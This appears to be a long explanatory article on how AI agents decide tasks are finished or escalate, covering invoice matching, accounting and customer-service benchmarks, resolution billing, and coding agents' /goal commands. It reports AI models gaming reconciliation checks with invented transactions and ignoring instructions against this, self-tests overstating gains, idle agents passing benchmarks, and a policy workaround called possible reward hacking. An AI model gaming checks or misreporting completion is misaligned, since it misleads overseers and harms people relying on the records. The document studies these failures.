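An agent that matches everything is expected to make 4.5 errors on the 900 easy invoices and 20 on the 100 doubtful ones. Escalating the doubtful ones costs $800 and avoids $8,000 of expected losses. A manager who judges agents by their match rate will prefer that they match everything, which is the most expensive policy. Accuracy can mislead the manager too, because matching everything is right for almost 98 per cent of invoices.

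The threshold for review should depend on the amount at risk. If a wrong match can cost no more than the amount of the bill, a $50 invoice is worth reviewing only when p, the probability that the match is correct, is below 84 per cent. For a $40,000 invoice with the whole amount at risk, the threshold is 99.98 per cent, so in practice a person should review nearly every one. When reviewers have time for only a few cases, the agent should send them the invoices with the highest expected loss, (1 − p)L, where L is the amount at risk. These may not be the invoices it is least sure about.

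Reviewers also make mistakes. Let d be the share of wrong matches that a reviewer catches, and assume that the reviewer never changes a correct one. Escalation is worthwhile when (1 − p)dL > c. If d is one half, escalating the doubtful hundred costs $6,600 in total and is still the cheapest policy. Escalating everything costs $12,900, more than matching everything. Reviewers who receive a thousand invoices, nearly all of them fine, may well become less attentive, so a very cautious agent can lower the quality of the reviews it relies on.

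All of this assumes that somebody knows p. If the agent reports 99 per cent confidence in the doubtful hundred, it will match them under the rule, and the company is back to $9,800. The manager can test the agent's confidence by having a person check a random sample of its matches. But to be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 2 per cent, the manager needs about 150 checks without an error, which would cost $1,200 at $8 each. The manager also has to sample easy and difficult invoices separately, because the easy ones can hide a high error rate among the difficult ones.

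### A year of real accounts

In July 2025, Penrose, a group of AI researchers in New York, published AccountingBench, which tests whether language models can do a company's monthly close. For the close, an accountant records the month's transactions, assigns them to the right accounts, and reconciles the balances with outside records such as bank statements. A team member announced the results on Hacker News, in a post copied by frontpage. The test used a year of data from a real company's payment, card, payroll and banking systems. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025), the company sold software by subscription and had millions of dollars in revenue. Penrose used a certified public accountant's figures as the baseline.

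Team members explained in a second discussion, copied by frontpage, that the models could query the database, run Python code and build new tools. The models started with the company's list of accounts and eight months of earlier transactions, which showed how its accountants had treated similar cases. The team reset each model's working context every month, but the model could still look up its past decisions and comments.

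The strongest models, Claude 4 and Grok 4, came within one per cent of the accountant's balances in the first month. Every model accumulated errors over the year, and Public Accountant reports that balances eventually diverged by more than 15 per cent, or about half a million dollars. According to Penrose's report, as quoted in the forum discussion, the team ran each experiment three times and charted the run with the highest final accuracy, so a typical run may have been less accurate.

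A team member attributed the good start to clean opening balances and many similar past transactions to use as examples. Later, the models met discrepancies they couldn't explain, such as an opening balance that differed from the bank statement's by more than $100,000. Each month began with the previous month's closing balances, so one month's errors made the next month harder.

In some runs, the models passed the reconciliation checks by inventing transactions or pulling in unrelated ones until the numbers added up. A reader quoted one log entry from the report in which the model wrote, "Let me just find a historical transaction that would make up the difference". The models could game the check this way because they could write to the ledger it examined. The team had added explicit instructions against this, which reduced the problem at first, but the models eventually ignored them.

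In other runs, the models gave up instead. When they couldn't explain a balance, they often did nothing or made a first pass without removing duplicates. The team also saw Claude abandon a tool after two or three errors, sometimes after it had already fixed the fault, and not use it again that session.

One forum reader wrote that for this work they would want a model that gives up, as long as it hands the problem back to a person. Another doubted that models can tell when they are unsure, having seen them express complete certainty about wrong answers. Both have a point. A model that stops does less harm than one that hides a $100,000 discrepancy with an invented payment, but if it leaves no note, a partly processed month can look finished to whoever opens it next. To escalate the problem rather than just give up, the agent has to report which balance it couldn't explain and what it tried.

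Forum readers pointed out that human bookkeepers also commit the first failure, inserting entries to force a balance. Accountants call such an entry a plug. But an auditor can ask a bookkeeper about a plug, and the bookkeeper may lose their job over it, whereas the only deterrent for the models in this test was an instruction not to insert one.

The delayed damage also changes the escalation threshold. In the earlier example, a wrong match cost $400. If it distorts the next six closes before anyone notices, finding and undoing it might cost $2,000. Even an invoice with a 99.5 per cent chance of a correct match then has an expected loss of $10, which is more than the $8 cost of a review. Escalating only the hundred doubtful invoices now has an expected cost of $9,800, compared with $8,000 for escalating every invoice. Finding errors sooner makes it safer to let the agent match invoices on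 its own.

The models put some transactions in the wrong category. Claude recorded a hosting bill as a software subscription when it belonged under the cost of providing the company's product. One reader objected that no accountant could be expected to know this without asking. The team replied that earlier ledger entries showed how to treat hosting costs, and that the models often, but not always, followed them. Public Accountant says that Digits, which sells accounting software, tested 19 general-purpose models on 17,792 real transactions and found that none classified more than 70 per cent correctly. Digits' own system did better, though the company has an interest in reporting that. The system reduced coding errors partly by blocking any category that wasn't on the client's list of accounts, a method that is easy to copy.

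AccountingBench covers only one company and models from mid-2025, and better models may drift less. The check would still be weak, because any agent that can write the records used to judge it can pass without doing the work. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes one alternative and compares it to the independent audit of a company's accounts. The system sets acceptance criteria in advance, and separate critic agents can veto the result, so the agent that did the work can't declare it complete. The company that built the system reports that it intercepted over 90 per cent of errors before users saw them, at 38.6 per cent extra cost. A critic that reads the same falsified ledger may also be fooled, so it needs to get the bank statement directly from the bank.

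### Documents that contradict each other

In AccountingBench, nobody could say in advance which discrepancies a model should resolve and which it should report. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) removed this ambiguity by using invented businesses. People wrote the scenarios, accounting rules and document templates, and a program combined them into bundles of invoices, bank statements, contracts and irrelevant documents. The program also kept each business's books, so it could compute the correct answer exactly.

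For each bundle, the model has to produce journal entries, which record each transaction as a movement between accounts, and cite the supporting documents. It also has to produce a balance sheet, which summarizes what the business owns and owes, and determine whether the documents contradict each other. The test contains 480 consistent bundles and 230 with a deliberate contradiction, such as a wrong invoice total or an invalid tax exemption certificate. For a contradictory bundle, the correct answer identifies the type of contradiction and leaves the entries and balance sheet empty. This is similar to "matched or escalated", and an agent can't do well by escalating everything, because it would fail the 480 consistent bundles.

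Tumpati and colleagues tested six models, and the best, GPT-5, reported an exactly correct balance sheet for about 46 per cent of the consistent bundles. They also calculated a second balance sheet from each model's journal entries. For GPT-5 the two scores were almost identical, but DeepSeek Chat reported a correct balance sheet only 6.7 per cent of the time, while its entries produced one 47.3 per cent of the time. Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen 3 235B and Claude Haiku 4.5 had gaps of 26 to 31 percentage points. Grok-4.3 had a smaller gap because it submitted only 40 per cent of the expected entries, and its balance sheets agreed fairly well with books that were missing most of the transactions.

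A balance sheet that doesn't follow from the model's own entries is poor evidence that the task is complete. Companies can avoid much of this problem by letting ordinary accounting software do the adding, as they already do for human bookkeepers. But with GPT-5 and DeepSeek Chat, more than half of the consistent bundles would still have a wrong balance sheet. The difficulty of the accounting also made a large difference. Gemini 3 Flash reported a correct balance sheet for roughly nine in ten of the easiest bundles and almost none of the hardest, which combine matters such as foreign currency and deferred tax.

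The citations were less accurate than the sums. In a smaller set of 143 bundles, 52 per cent of Gemini's entries with the right accounts and amount cited the wrong documents. Stronger instructions on citing lowered the figure by only 1.4 percentage points, while removing the irrelevant documents lowered it by 26.4, so the model's main difficulty was picking out the right evidence. This matters for escalation because a reviewer who follows a wrong citation either wastes time or approves the payment based on an unrelated document.

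The experiment most useful to anyone designing a check gave the models feedback. Software compared each reported balance sheet with the one implied by the model's entries, showed the model any differences, and allowed one revision. For example, a model might learn that it had reported current assets of $48,500 while its entries implied $51,300. This feedback raised the share of correct balance sheets by 30 to 33 points in the three models tested, but the models became worse at identifying contradictory documents. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 52 points and Qwen lost 17, while Gemini's loss of 13 points could have been due to chance.

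Tumpati and colleagues explain that when a model has missed a contradiction, it gets feedback to reconcile its figures but no reason to reconsider the documents. So a check added to improve matching made two of the models worse at recognising when they should escalate. The feedback could instead include both ways to end the task, either correcting the figures or reporting that the documents can't be reconciled. They didn't test such a message, so it is unclear how much it would help.

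Without that feedback, the six models together detected a problem in 1,110 of 1,380 attempts at the contradictory bundles, or about 80 per cent, and identified the right contradiction in 994. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* warns that a model may spot a discrepancy early on and then omit it from the final entry. Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) report in *APEX-Accounting* that no model passed more than 2.6 per cent of that benchmark's tasks on all eight attempts.

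FinBalance probably makes the accounting look easier than it is, because its documents are clean text without handwriting or missing pages. But its scores understate what current AI can do, since several of the models were small or fast versions and GPT-5 ran at low reasoning effort. The labels seem sound. A certified accountant reviewed all 143 bundles in the smaller set and rejected none.

### Building an agent that flags invoices

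Companies usually need an agent that follows their own contracts and policies, and they may ask a language model to build it. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can do this. In one of its seven tasks, a model builds an agent that checks supplier invoices against contracts and company policy and flags anomalies. The model can question a simulated business user and work with sample data. The finished agent then handles 60 cases that the model has not seen, and a program determines 80 per cent of the score.

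Each model builds the agent three times. For every case, the benchmark takes the lowest score among the three agents, so one lucky build can't make up for two unreliable ones. Claude Opus 5 scored 97 per cent on the invoice task by this measure, which suggests that a strong model can already build a dependable invoice checker under good conditions. But scores depended heavily on the software and instructions around the model. GPT-5.5 scored 81.4 per cent in its maker's coding tool and no more than 11 per cent in the benchmark's standard harness.

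Opus 5 fell from 97 to 26 per cent when the same harness required it to write its own test and keep improving the agent against that test. Srivastava and colleagues found that the models' own tests were often too small and too easy, with a median of 7.5 examples. Across all the tasks, 65 per cent of builds scored near-perfectly on the builder's own test. In one step on the invoice task, an agent built by the older Claude Opus 4.8 gained 54.9 points on its builder's test and nothing on the unseen cases.

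That is a single step, and over all seven tasks the builders' tests were less misleading. The builder's score and the unseen score both changed 11 times, and they moved in the same direction in 10 of those. The bigger problem was that the tests overstated the size of the improvement. Opus 4.8's own tests showed an average gain of 16.9 points per build, while the unseen cases showed a gain of 3.2. A manager can use such a test to choose between two versions of an agent, but should measure the agent's error rate on invoices that the builder had no access to.

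The simulated user also makes the task harder by describing it only broadly and revealing details when asked. Even Opus 5 obtained only 65 per cent of the requirements across the benchmark. In a real company, one of the missing requirements might be that someone must call the site manager before paying a certain supplier. An agent built without that rule can still match every invoice correctly under the rules it has, and its builder won't have written a test for the missing one.

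### Accountants who keep the final decision

Evidence from working accountants is more encouraging, though it concerns people using AI, not agents working alone. Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT studied AI-based accounting software with the company that makes it. They analysed hundreds of thousands of transaction entries from 79 small and midsize firms, according to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*. Murray (2025), writing for Stanford's business school, says the software automates repetitive work and flags issues as they arise. The accountant remains responsible for the result.

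Accountants who used the software supported more clients and finished their monthly statements 7.5 days sooner. Public Accountant reports that they moved 8.5 per cent of their time from data entry to tasks such as talking to clients and checking quality, and that their ledgers became 12 per cent more detailed. Faster closing is useful because an error found sooner has had less time to distort later accounts.

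These figures don't show whether the software flagged the right items. A more detailed ledger is often more useful, but its totals can still be wrong. The firms had also chosen to buy the software, and the researchers relied on its maker for access, so firms with messier books or less enthusiasm might gain less.

The most experienced accountants benefited most, and MIT Sloan stresses that people still need judgement to evaluate the AI's work. This fits the escalation formula, because an experienced accountant catches a larger share of the wrong matches, which raises d, and probably needs less time per case, which lowers c. Both changes make it worthwhile to escalate more invoices. A firm that saves money by giving the flagged items to its newest employee should therefore expect reviews to catch fewer wrong matches, and it may not find out how many were missed until an audit.

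## Customer service: resolved or handed to a person

A customer-service task ends when the problem is resolved or handed to a person. Unlike whether an invoice matches its order, whether a problem is resolved depends partly on the customer's opinion. A customer may be happy with a wrong answer or angry about a correct one, and many leave without saying anything. Researchers who test customer-service agents mostly avoid this difficulty by checking the company's records, but companies that charge for each resolution have to decide whether to bill when a customer stops replying.

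### Scoring a conversation by its database

The best-known test is τ-bench, released in June 2024 by Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents. The original version has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. A language model plays the customer, following written instructions, while the agent has a policy document and tools that read or change the company's database. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the agent passes if the final database matches the one correct version prepared in advance and its messages include all the information the task requires. A program checks both, searching the messages for the exact text.

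Suppose a customer wants to return a lamp and keep the rest of the order. The correct database contains a return request for the lamp and no other change. An agent that returns the whole order fails, even if the customer thanks it warmly. Taking forty clumsy messages to return only the lamp still counts as a pass. Whether the agent claims to have finished doesn't affect the score, which is a strength of the method.

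The agent can also call a tool that transfers the customer to a human. Under the policy, it should do this only for requests it has no power to handle. A transfer doesn't change the database, so the final database should match the initial one whether the agent should have transferred the customer or refused the request. An agent that refuses a customer it should have transferred will therefore usually pass. An agent that transfers every customer will fail the database comparison only on tasks where the database should have changed.

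τ²-bench, the 2025 version, gave the customer more to do. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), it added 114 telecom tasks in which customer and agent both have tools. To fix a phone connection, for example, the agent may have to talk the customer through changing a setting that the agent can't reach itself.

### What repeated trials add

A customer with a cancelled flight gets one conversation, and an airline with thousands of such customers needs the agent to succeed in nearly all of them. τ-bench therefore has a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k separate attempts at the same task. If it succeeds in c out of n attempts, the estimate for that task is

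pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The final score is the average over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in six of eight attempts has a pass^1 of 75 per cent, but its pass^4 is 15/70, or 21 per cent. The similar-looking pass@k asks for only one success in k attempts. On that measure, the same agent scores 100 per cent for k = 4, because with only two failures, any four attempts include a success.

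The measure also distinguishes between agents with the same success rate on a single attempt. An agent with a 60 per cent chance of solving each task has a pass^4 of 13 per cent, while one that always solves the same 60 per cent of tasks and never solves the rest has a pass^4 of 60 per cent. A company would much prefer the consistent agent, because staff could learn which requests to handle themselves from the start.

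### Passing by doing nothing

Passing consistently means little if the check is wrong. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38 per cent of the original airline tasks and 6.0 per cent of the retail tasks. The figures are the same for any k, because the agent behaves the same way every time.

In one of these tasks, a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent is supposed to look up the ticket and refuse if it is non-refundable. Refusing leaves the database unchanged, and the task requires no particular text, so ignoring the customer gets the same score as a correct refusal. When a task does require particular text, that requirement is also easy to exploit. An agent that outputs all the data it can find passes 40 per cent of the airline tasks and 9.6 per cent of the retail tasks.

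Some agents that tried to help scored lower than this. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark*, a leaderboard page for the same 50 airline tasks, lists four agents with accuracies between 21.3 and 35.6 per cent. A wrong cancellation is worse than no action, so an idle agent can reasonably outscore a careless one. But the customer has no answer in either case, and a score of 38 per cent doesn't show that.

One remedy is to check the agent's steps as well as the result. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) counts a run as successful only if it produces the intended result and every tool call follows the policy. For example, an airline agent has to confirm that the passenger has not yet flown before it cancels a booking. If it skips that step and the passenger happens not to have flown, the database will still be correct, and a test that only compares databases will pass the run.

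The system developed by He and colleagues makes the agent write a plan before it acts. Each plan ends either in an accepting state, where the task is complete, or in a halting state, where the agent cannot safely proceed. A refusal is therefore a defined ending that the agent reaches through specific steps, such as looking up the booking and finding that it is too old to cancel. Software tries to prove that the plan follows the rules, and a monitor blocks any tool call that would break one. In 207 tasks with four models, they found no violations, while the other methods they tested complied at most 93 per cent of the time. Task success was also between 4.7 and 43.9 percentage points higher than with the best alternative. However, the rules apply only to tool calls, so an agent could follow all of them and still tell the customer something false.

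### Failing an agent that found another way

A benchmark that accepts only one final database state can also fail an agent that helped the customer. Anthropic's November 2025 announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, describes a case from τ²-bench. A customer with a basic economy ticket wants to fly two days later than booked. The airline doesn't allow flight changes on these tickets, so the expected outcome is a refusal. But the policy lets customers change cabin on any ticket. The model proposed upgrading the customer first and then changing the flights under the new cabin's rules, and the benchmark scored this as a failure.

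Anthropic calls the solution legitimate because the policy permits each step. It also concedes that in other contexts, finding clever ways around intended constraints could count as reward hacking, a form of gaming the check. The Decoder discusses the case under a heading about rule-bending.

Whether the upgrade was good service or a loophole depends on why the airline has the rule. If the airline wants customers to pay for flexibility, the upgrade achieves that. If it wants to keep basic economy passengers on their original flights, the agent has defeated the rule's purpose while obeying its wording. Anthropic has an obvious interest in calling it good service, but the benchmark's verdict has no better basis, because the expected database reflects only the outcomes its author thought of. A deployed agent could escalate with a specific question: "The policy seems to allow an upgrade followed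 by a flight change. Do you want me to offer this?" The agent could then apply the airline's answer to later customers.

Many failures came simply from faulty tasks. Princeton HAL reports known faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including incorrect answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions. The highest accuracy it lists on all 50 tasks is 58.8 per cent. Its *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists an agent at 83.1 per cent on the 26 tasks without known faults. A company that relied on the original scores would have greatly underestimated these agents.

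*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studied which of an agent's mistakes matter, separating steps that change the database from steps that only read it. Each additional deviation in a changing step reduced the odds of success by up to 92 per cent on airline tasks and 96 per cent on retail tasks. At the airline figure, an agent with an 80 per cent chance of success would drop to about 24 per cent after one such deviation. The result is partly due to how τ-bench works, because a useless lookup doesn't alter the final database. Still, it supports asking for confirmation before an agent changes a record, while letting it read freely.

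### The current version and its scores

The 2024 test is now mostly of historical interest. Its successor, τ³-bench, came out in March 2026, according to co-author Victor Barres. Harbor's *sierra-research/tau3-bench* (2026) lists 375 tasks in the airline, retail, telecom and banking domains. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* reports corrections to wrong expected actions in the older tasks, many from an Amazon audit and others from Anthropic.

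In the banking tasks, the agent has to find the relevant rules among 698 internal documents. To handle a disputed payment, it might need to find the right policy, freeze the card, open the dispute and issue a temporary credit, in that order. The best model at launch, GPT-5.2, solved about 25 per cent of the tasks. Giving it the exact documents it needed raised this to only 40 per cent, so most of its failures had a cause other than difficulty finding the rules.

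Sierra later tested 11 model variants on the banking tasks. GPT-5.5 did best, solving 37.4 per cent on the first attempt. That is 11.9 points above the launch result, so the figure may soon be out of date. Frontier models routinely exceed 80 per cent on airline, retail and telecom tasks. The best pass^4 on banking at launch was 9.3 per cent. If every task had been equally hard, a model that solved a quarter of them on the first attempt would have solved less than half of one per cent in all four attempts, so its successes must have been concentrated in a small group of tasks that it could solve fairly reliably.

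Small differences between scores mean little. Steel, a site that collects results from elsewhere, lists single runs of Claude Fable 5.1 with scores from 74.7 to 79.3 per cent on airline tasks, depending on which company hosted the model.

*τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), the newest benchmark in the family, tests how well a model can build a customer-service agent. It gives the model a business's records, a client with requirements, existing code and a limit on running costs, then tests the finished agent on simulated customers that the model has not seen. The models told the client almost nothing and tended to deliver the first design that ran, so an agent may go into service without its builder having asked what the client counts as resolved.

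All of these tests use simulated customers, which *Lost in Simulation* argues are unreliable substitutes for real ones. Even if the simulations were perfect, the score wouldn't depend on whether the customer is satisfied. A customer may post an angry review after the agent correctly refuses a refund, and will probably thank the agent for wrongly granting one.

### What a customer's silence costs

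Once an agent serves real customers, nobody has prepared a correct final database for each conversation. Companies that charge by the resolution therefore look for signs that the customer is satisfied. Intercom sells an agent called Fin, and its current terms, which Sher sets out in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, distinguish these endings for customer support:

| How the conversation ends | Intercom's term | Charge |
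|---|---|---|
| The customer replies "OK thanks" or similar | Confirmed resolution | $0.99 |
| The customer gets an answer and leaves without asking for more help | Assumed resolution | $0.99 |
| Fin follows a procedure that the company designed to end with a person | Procedure handoff | $0.99 |
| The customer asks for a person, or Fin detects frustration and passes the conversation on | Escalation | None |
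| Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer doesn't reply | Abandoned | None |

In an assumed resolution, Intercom treats the absence of a complaint as success. Sher confirms that Intercom charges when a customer is frustrated by Fin's answer and leaves, unless Fin detects the frustration and hands the conversation to a person. If the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom deducts the charge.

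A company can have Fin collect information from a customer who has asked for a person. If the customer then stops responding, Intercom still marks the conversation as resolved and charges for it, although it promises elsewhere in the same terms never to bill for a request for a person. The customer has already indicated that the answer wasn't enough by asking for a person, and their later silence doesn't show that the problem was solved.

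Buyers could easily miss the rule about silence. Stripe, which handles Intercom's billing, mentions the silent endings in one article, but its *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* says that Intercom charges only when a customer confirms that the answer worked.

Zendesk sells competing software. Its terms for conversation bots require both 72 hours of inactivity and an AI evaluation that finds the bot's response relevant before a request counts as resolved. If the customer gives no feedback, a language model judges the conversation. Zendesk says this model checks whether the agent resolved the request, and that it doesn't charge for conversations that fail the check.

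This is a better check than relying on the customer's silence, because a model can detect that a question about a refund got an answer about delivery times. But the model can only evaluate what is in the conversation. If the agent tells a customer to restart a router, the customer finds out whether that helped after the conversation has ended. Zendesk runs this check itself, and it also sells the agent and bills for it.

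In May 2026, Zendesk began to report two kinds of success separately. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) defines a "contained" resolution as a request that the agent handled without human involvement or follow-up. A "verified" resolution also has signals that the outcome was complete and satisfactory. Zendesk bills only for verified resolutions, but the resolution rate it shows companies now includes both. Suppose 400 of 1,000 conversations are verified and another 150 are contained. The reported rate rises from 40 to 55 per cent, although the service hasn't changed. Zendesk says that the old categories undervalued what its agents do and that customers found the link to billing unclear. A manager comparing this year's rate with last year's should use the verified figure or Zendesk's recalculated history.

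### The case for charging this way

Vendors have a reasonable argument for charging per resolution. Software companies used to charge for each employee with an account, whether or not the software helped anyone. With a price per resolution, Sher writes in *Fin AI Agent resolutions*, a company pays only when Fin does what the company cares about most. The vendor bears the cost of failed attempts, so it has a reason to improve the agent.

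It is also reasonable to count some silent endings as resolved, because customers who got what they wanted often close the window, and a rule that required a thank-you would miss them. Pressing every customer for a reply would annoy those whose problem is solved. A thank-you isn't conclusive either, since a customer told that a refund will arrive in five days will say thanks before knowing whether it does.

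The vendor earns the same $0.99 whether the customer was satisfied or gave up. An agent that makes it tedious to reach a person could increase the number of assumed resolutions. The terms limit this by making many escalations free, and a company can switch Fin off if it notices poor service, but the resolution rate won't help it notice. Zendesk's *Automated resolution rate* warns that different definitions of "resolved" can inflate performance or hide gaps.

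### Repeat contacts and surveys

Customers whose problem persists often get in touch again, but they may start a new conversation or use another channel. Intercom's deduction applies only if they return to the same conversation. Zendesk counts resolutions per conversation and, according to AppDirect's *Zendesk Automated Resolutions*, treats one person's visits over several channels, browsers or devices as separate interactions. Someone who gives up on a chat and phones the next day may therefore still count as a success in the chat statistics. If they open a new chat instead, the vendor may charge twice for one problem.

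To catch these cases, a company can link conversations by customer and subject and look for repeats, for example within a week. Suppose that Fin handles 1,000 conversations and Intercom bills $594 for 600 of them, counting 150 as confirmed resolutions and 450 as assumed ones. If 90 of the customers whose resolutions were assumed come back about the same problem through another channel, at most 510 problems were solved, and each cost at least $1.16.

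That still leaves out customers who gave up. A survey could ask the other 360 silent customers whether their problem is solved. If 100 reply, 25 of them say no, and those who don't reply are similar, another 90 problems are unsolved. The total falls to 420, at $1.41 each. But people who have given up on a company may also ignore its surveys, so the true total could be lower. The company should ask about satisfaction separately, because a correct refusal can close a customer's problem and still leave them unhappy with the company.

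Checking a sample by hand is simpler. In a comment on Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions*, one customer reported testing about 100 real tickets and finding that about 30 per cent of the supposed resolutions were wrong. Because of the 72-hour limit, Zendesk had already counted some requests as resolved by the time staff handled them after the weekend. This is one company's experience with automatic email replies and is weak evidence of the usual error rate, but the company found the problem by reading its own tickets. Both vendors now let companies see which conversations they counted.

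### Handing over as part of the plan

Intercom charges for a handover to a person only if the company using Fin planned it. If a bank wants a person to approve every change of address, for example, Fin can do everything the bank asked by collecting the details, checking them and passing the case on. Intercom argues that charging for planned handovers lets companies include a person where compliance rules require one. If Fin hands over because it can't answer, the company pays nothing. The escalation threshold for invoices also applies to these unplanned handovers, but here it depends on the harm from a wrong answer instead of the cost of a wrong match.

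Meta has tested a planned handover to a person who calls businesses on the customer's behalf. Its personal agent, Muse, can call American businesses to book appointments, check stock or get quotes. *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous* (Shivam, September 2026) relays Reuters' finding, from internal company posts, that Meta gave half of its employees a "human concierge" feature. It lets Muse pass a request to a trained contractor, who makes the call. One employee had reported that an insurance company kept hanging up when it recognised an AI caller.

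According to one of the posts, a Meta vice-president reported that human callers succeeded in 95 to 98 per cent of tests, and that calls by AI alone succeeded less often. The reports give no figure for the AI calls and don't define success. The contractors' success rate is impressive if they received only the calls that Muse had failed to complete, but if they received ordinary bookings, it may be about what anyone would achieve.

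Meta's results fit what is known about voice agents. In Sierra's tests under realistic conditions, with background noise, accents and interruptions, voice agents completed 26 to 38 per cent of tasks, compared with about 85 per cent for text agents that reason before they answer. An agent that mishears one letter of a name or email address can fail to identify the caller, and then it can't complete the rest of the task. *τ-Voice* attributes 79 to 90 per cent of the failures to the agents' own behaviour. Better speech recognition won't help when an insurer hangs up on automated callers.

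Google had a similar arrangement for Duplex, its earlier system for booking restaurants and appointments by telephone. Duplex could recognise when it couldn't finish a call and signal a human operator. Shivam reports that in 2019 a person started about a quarter of the calls and had to step in on 15 per cent of the rest. So people were involved in more than a third of all calls.

Muse's part ends when the contractor takes the request, but the user's task isn't finished until the dentist's appointment is booked. The end states should therefore distinguish "passed to a caller" from "booked". If Muse reported success at the handover, the user might turn up without an appointment.

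The contractor also needs information about the user. A caller booking a dentist needs only a name, a telephone number and some acceptable times, while an invoice reviewer generally needs every document that bears on the dispute. Meta's employees worried about how much information callers would receive, and one wrote that the company was "one bug away" from leaking unnecessary information to them. Another employee reported that a contractor had made a racist reference during a call. Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, said that feedback had been overwhelmingly positive and that the test was meant to guide privacy protections before any public release.

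## Coding agents that work until a stated condition holds

Programmers can check work with a test suite, which is better evidence than a customer's silence. A test suite is a set of small programs that run the code and compare its results with the expected ones, and anyone can easily rerun it. But someone still has to decide whether passing the tests means the job is finished, and by default the coding agent decides this itself when it stops. VentureBeat gives the example of an agent that appears to have moved code to a new system successfully but never compiled several of the pieces, which people take days to notice.

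In spring 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each added a /goal command to their coding agents, Codex and Claude Code. These agents normally wait for the user after each turn, a stretch of work that may include many commands and file edits. With /goal, the user writes a condition, and the agent keeps starting new turns until the condition holds. Willison (2026) noted OpenAI's version on 30 April in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, and gihyo.jp (2026) reports that OpenAI's version left its experimental stage on 21 May. Sean Brownell of the software company Sprinklr told VentureBeat that the two laboratories had shipped the same command within days but disagreed about "who gets to declare 'done.'"

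### Claude Code: a second model reads the conversation

After each turn, Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation so far to a second, smaller model, the evaluator. According to Anthropic, the evaluator returns one of three verdicts with a short reason. "Not yet met" starts another turn, with the reason as guidance for the agent. "Met" ends the run and records the goal as achieved, while "impossible" ends it and records a failure. Cohen and Levesque's agent could drop a goal on the same two grounds, but here a separate model decides whether they hold. VentureBeat's article from May mentions only two verdicts, done and not done, so "impossible" may be a later addition.

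The evaluator runs no commands and opens no files. If the condition is that all tests in a certain folder pass, the agent has to run them so that the output appears in the conversation, where the evaluator can read it. Anthropic therefore advises users to write conditions that the agent's own output can demonstrate, and recommends three parts:

- One measurable end state, such as a test result, a number of files or an empty queue.
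- A stated check, such as "`npm test` exits 0", which means that the test command finishes without reporting an error.
- Any constraints that matter, such as "no other test file is modified".

The user can limit the length of a run by adding a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns". The agent reports its progress against this clause, and the evaluator judges from the conversation whether the run has reached the limit. Because the limit depends on how two models interpret the clause, it is not a reliable way to cap spending. Claude Code counts turns for its status display, but this count resets to zero when the user resumes an interrupted session.

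The condition "all tests pass or stop after 20 turns" is also met if the agent uses all 20 turns and tests still fail, just as an agent that escalates every invoice meets its goal. None of the three verdicts means "out of budget", so the record could show the goal as achieved despite the failing tests. The user can reduce this risk by requiring a final report that states which half of the condition was met.

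Claude Code also stops the loop and returns control to the user if the agent answers the evaluator for several turns without using a tool. It clears the goal after an error that only the user can fix, such as an empty credit balance. After a temporary fault, such as an overloaded server, it retries up to three times and then pauses. It postpones the evaluation while a command is running in the background, so that the evaluator doesn't judge a half-finished test run.

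### Codex: the working model marks its own goal complete

OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* describes a goal as a contract about completion and recommends six parts:

- **Outcome:** what should be true at the end.
- **Verification surface:** the test, benchmark, report or other evidence that proves it.
- **Constraints:** what must not get worse along the way.
- **Boundaries:** the files, tools and data the agent may use.
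- **Iteration policy:** how the agent chooses its next step after each attempt.
- **Blocked stop condition:** when the agent should stop and report that no defensible path remains.

The outcome and the constraints make up the exit criterion, and the check examines the verification surface. Boundaries and the iteration policy limit how the agent reaches the outcome, which the exit criterion alone does not. The blocked stop condition defines when the agent should escalate.

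OpenAI lists four states for a goal: active, paused, complete and budget-limited. The user or the software controls pausing, resuming, clearing and the budget limit. The model can set a goal only to "complete" or to another state, "blocked", according to code quoted by 60ke in *OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析*. A copy of the model's instructions on CSDN allows it to report "blocked" only after the same obstacle has persisted for three consecutive turns and it can't make progress without outside help. A rule like this would have helped in AccountingBench, where Claude abandoned tools after two or three errors.

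The budget is a number of tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. When it runs out, Codex should stop substantive work, summarise its progress and the obstacles, and name the next useful step. OpenAI states that reaching the limit does not count as completing the goal, so the user can treat the summary as a report on unfinished work and decide whether to pay for more. AWS's *AGENTSUS01-BP05 Adopt specification-driven tasks for frontier agents and long-running workflows* recommends setting token and time limits before a long run. It adds that an agent that starts other agents must pass on only its remaining budget. Otherwise, an agent with a million tokens could start five helpers with a million each, and together they could far exceed the original limit.

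Codex differs from Claude Code mainly in that the model doing the work also marks the goal complete. OpenAI requires the model to check its work against concrete evidence such as files, test results and logs first, rather than rely on its belief that it is probably done. *Goal Mode in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) describes the audit that Codex's instructions require, in which the model must turn the objective into deliverables, match each requirement to evidence and inspect that evidence. It may not accept passing tests as proof unless they cover the whole objective.

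This procedure is sensible, but no independent party carries it out. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* tells users that Codex will stop when "it's confident it has reached the stopping condition", and that they don't need to monitor the run. Codex's confidence may not match the evidence, as can also happen with Rao and Georgeff's committed agent.

| How the run ends | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
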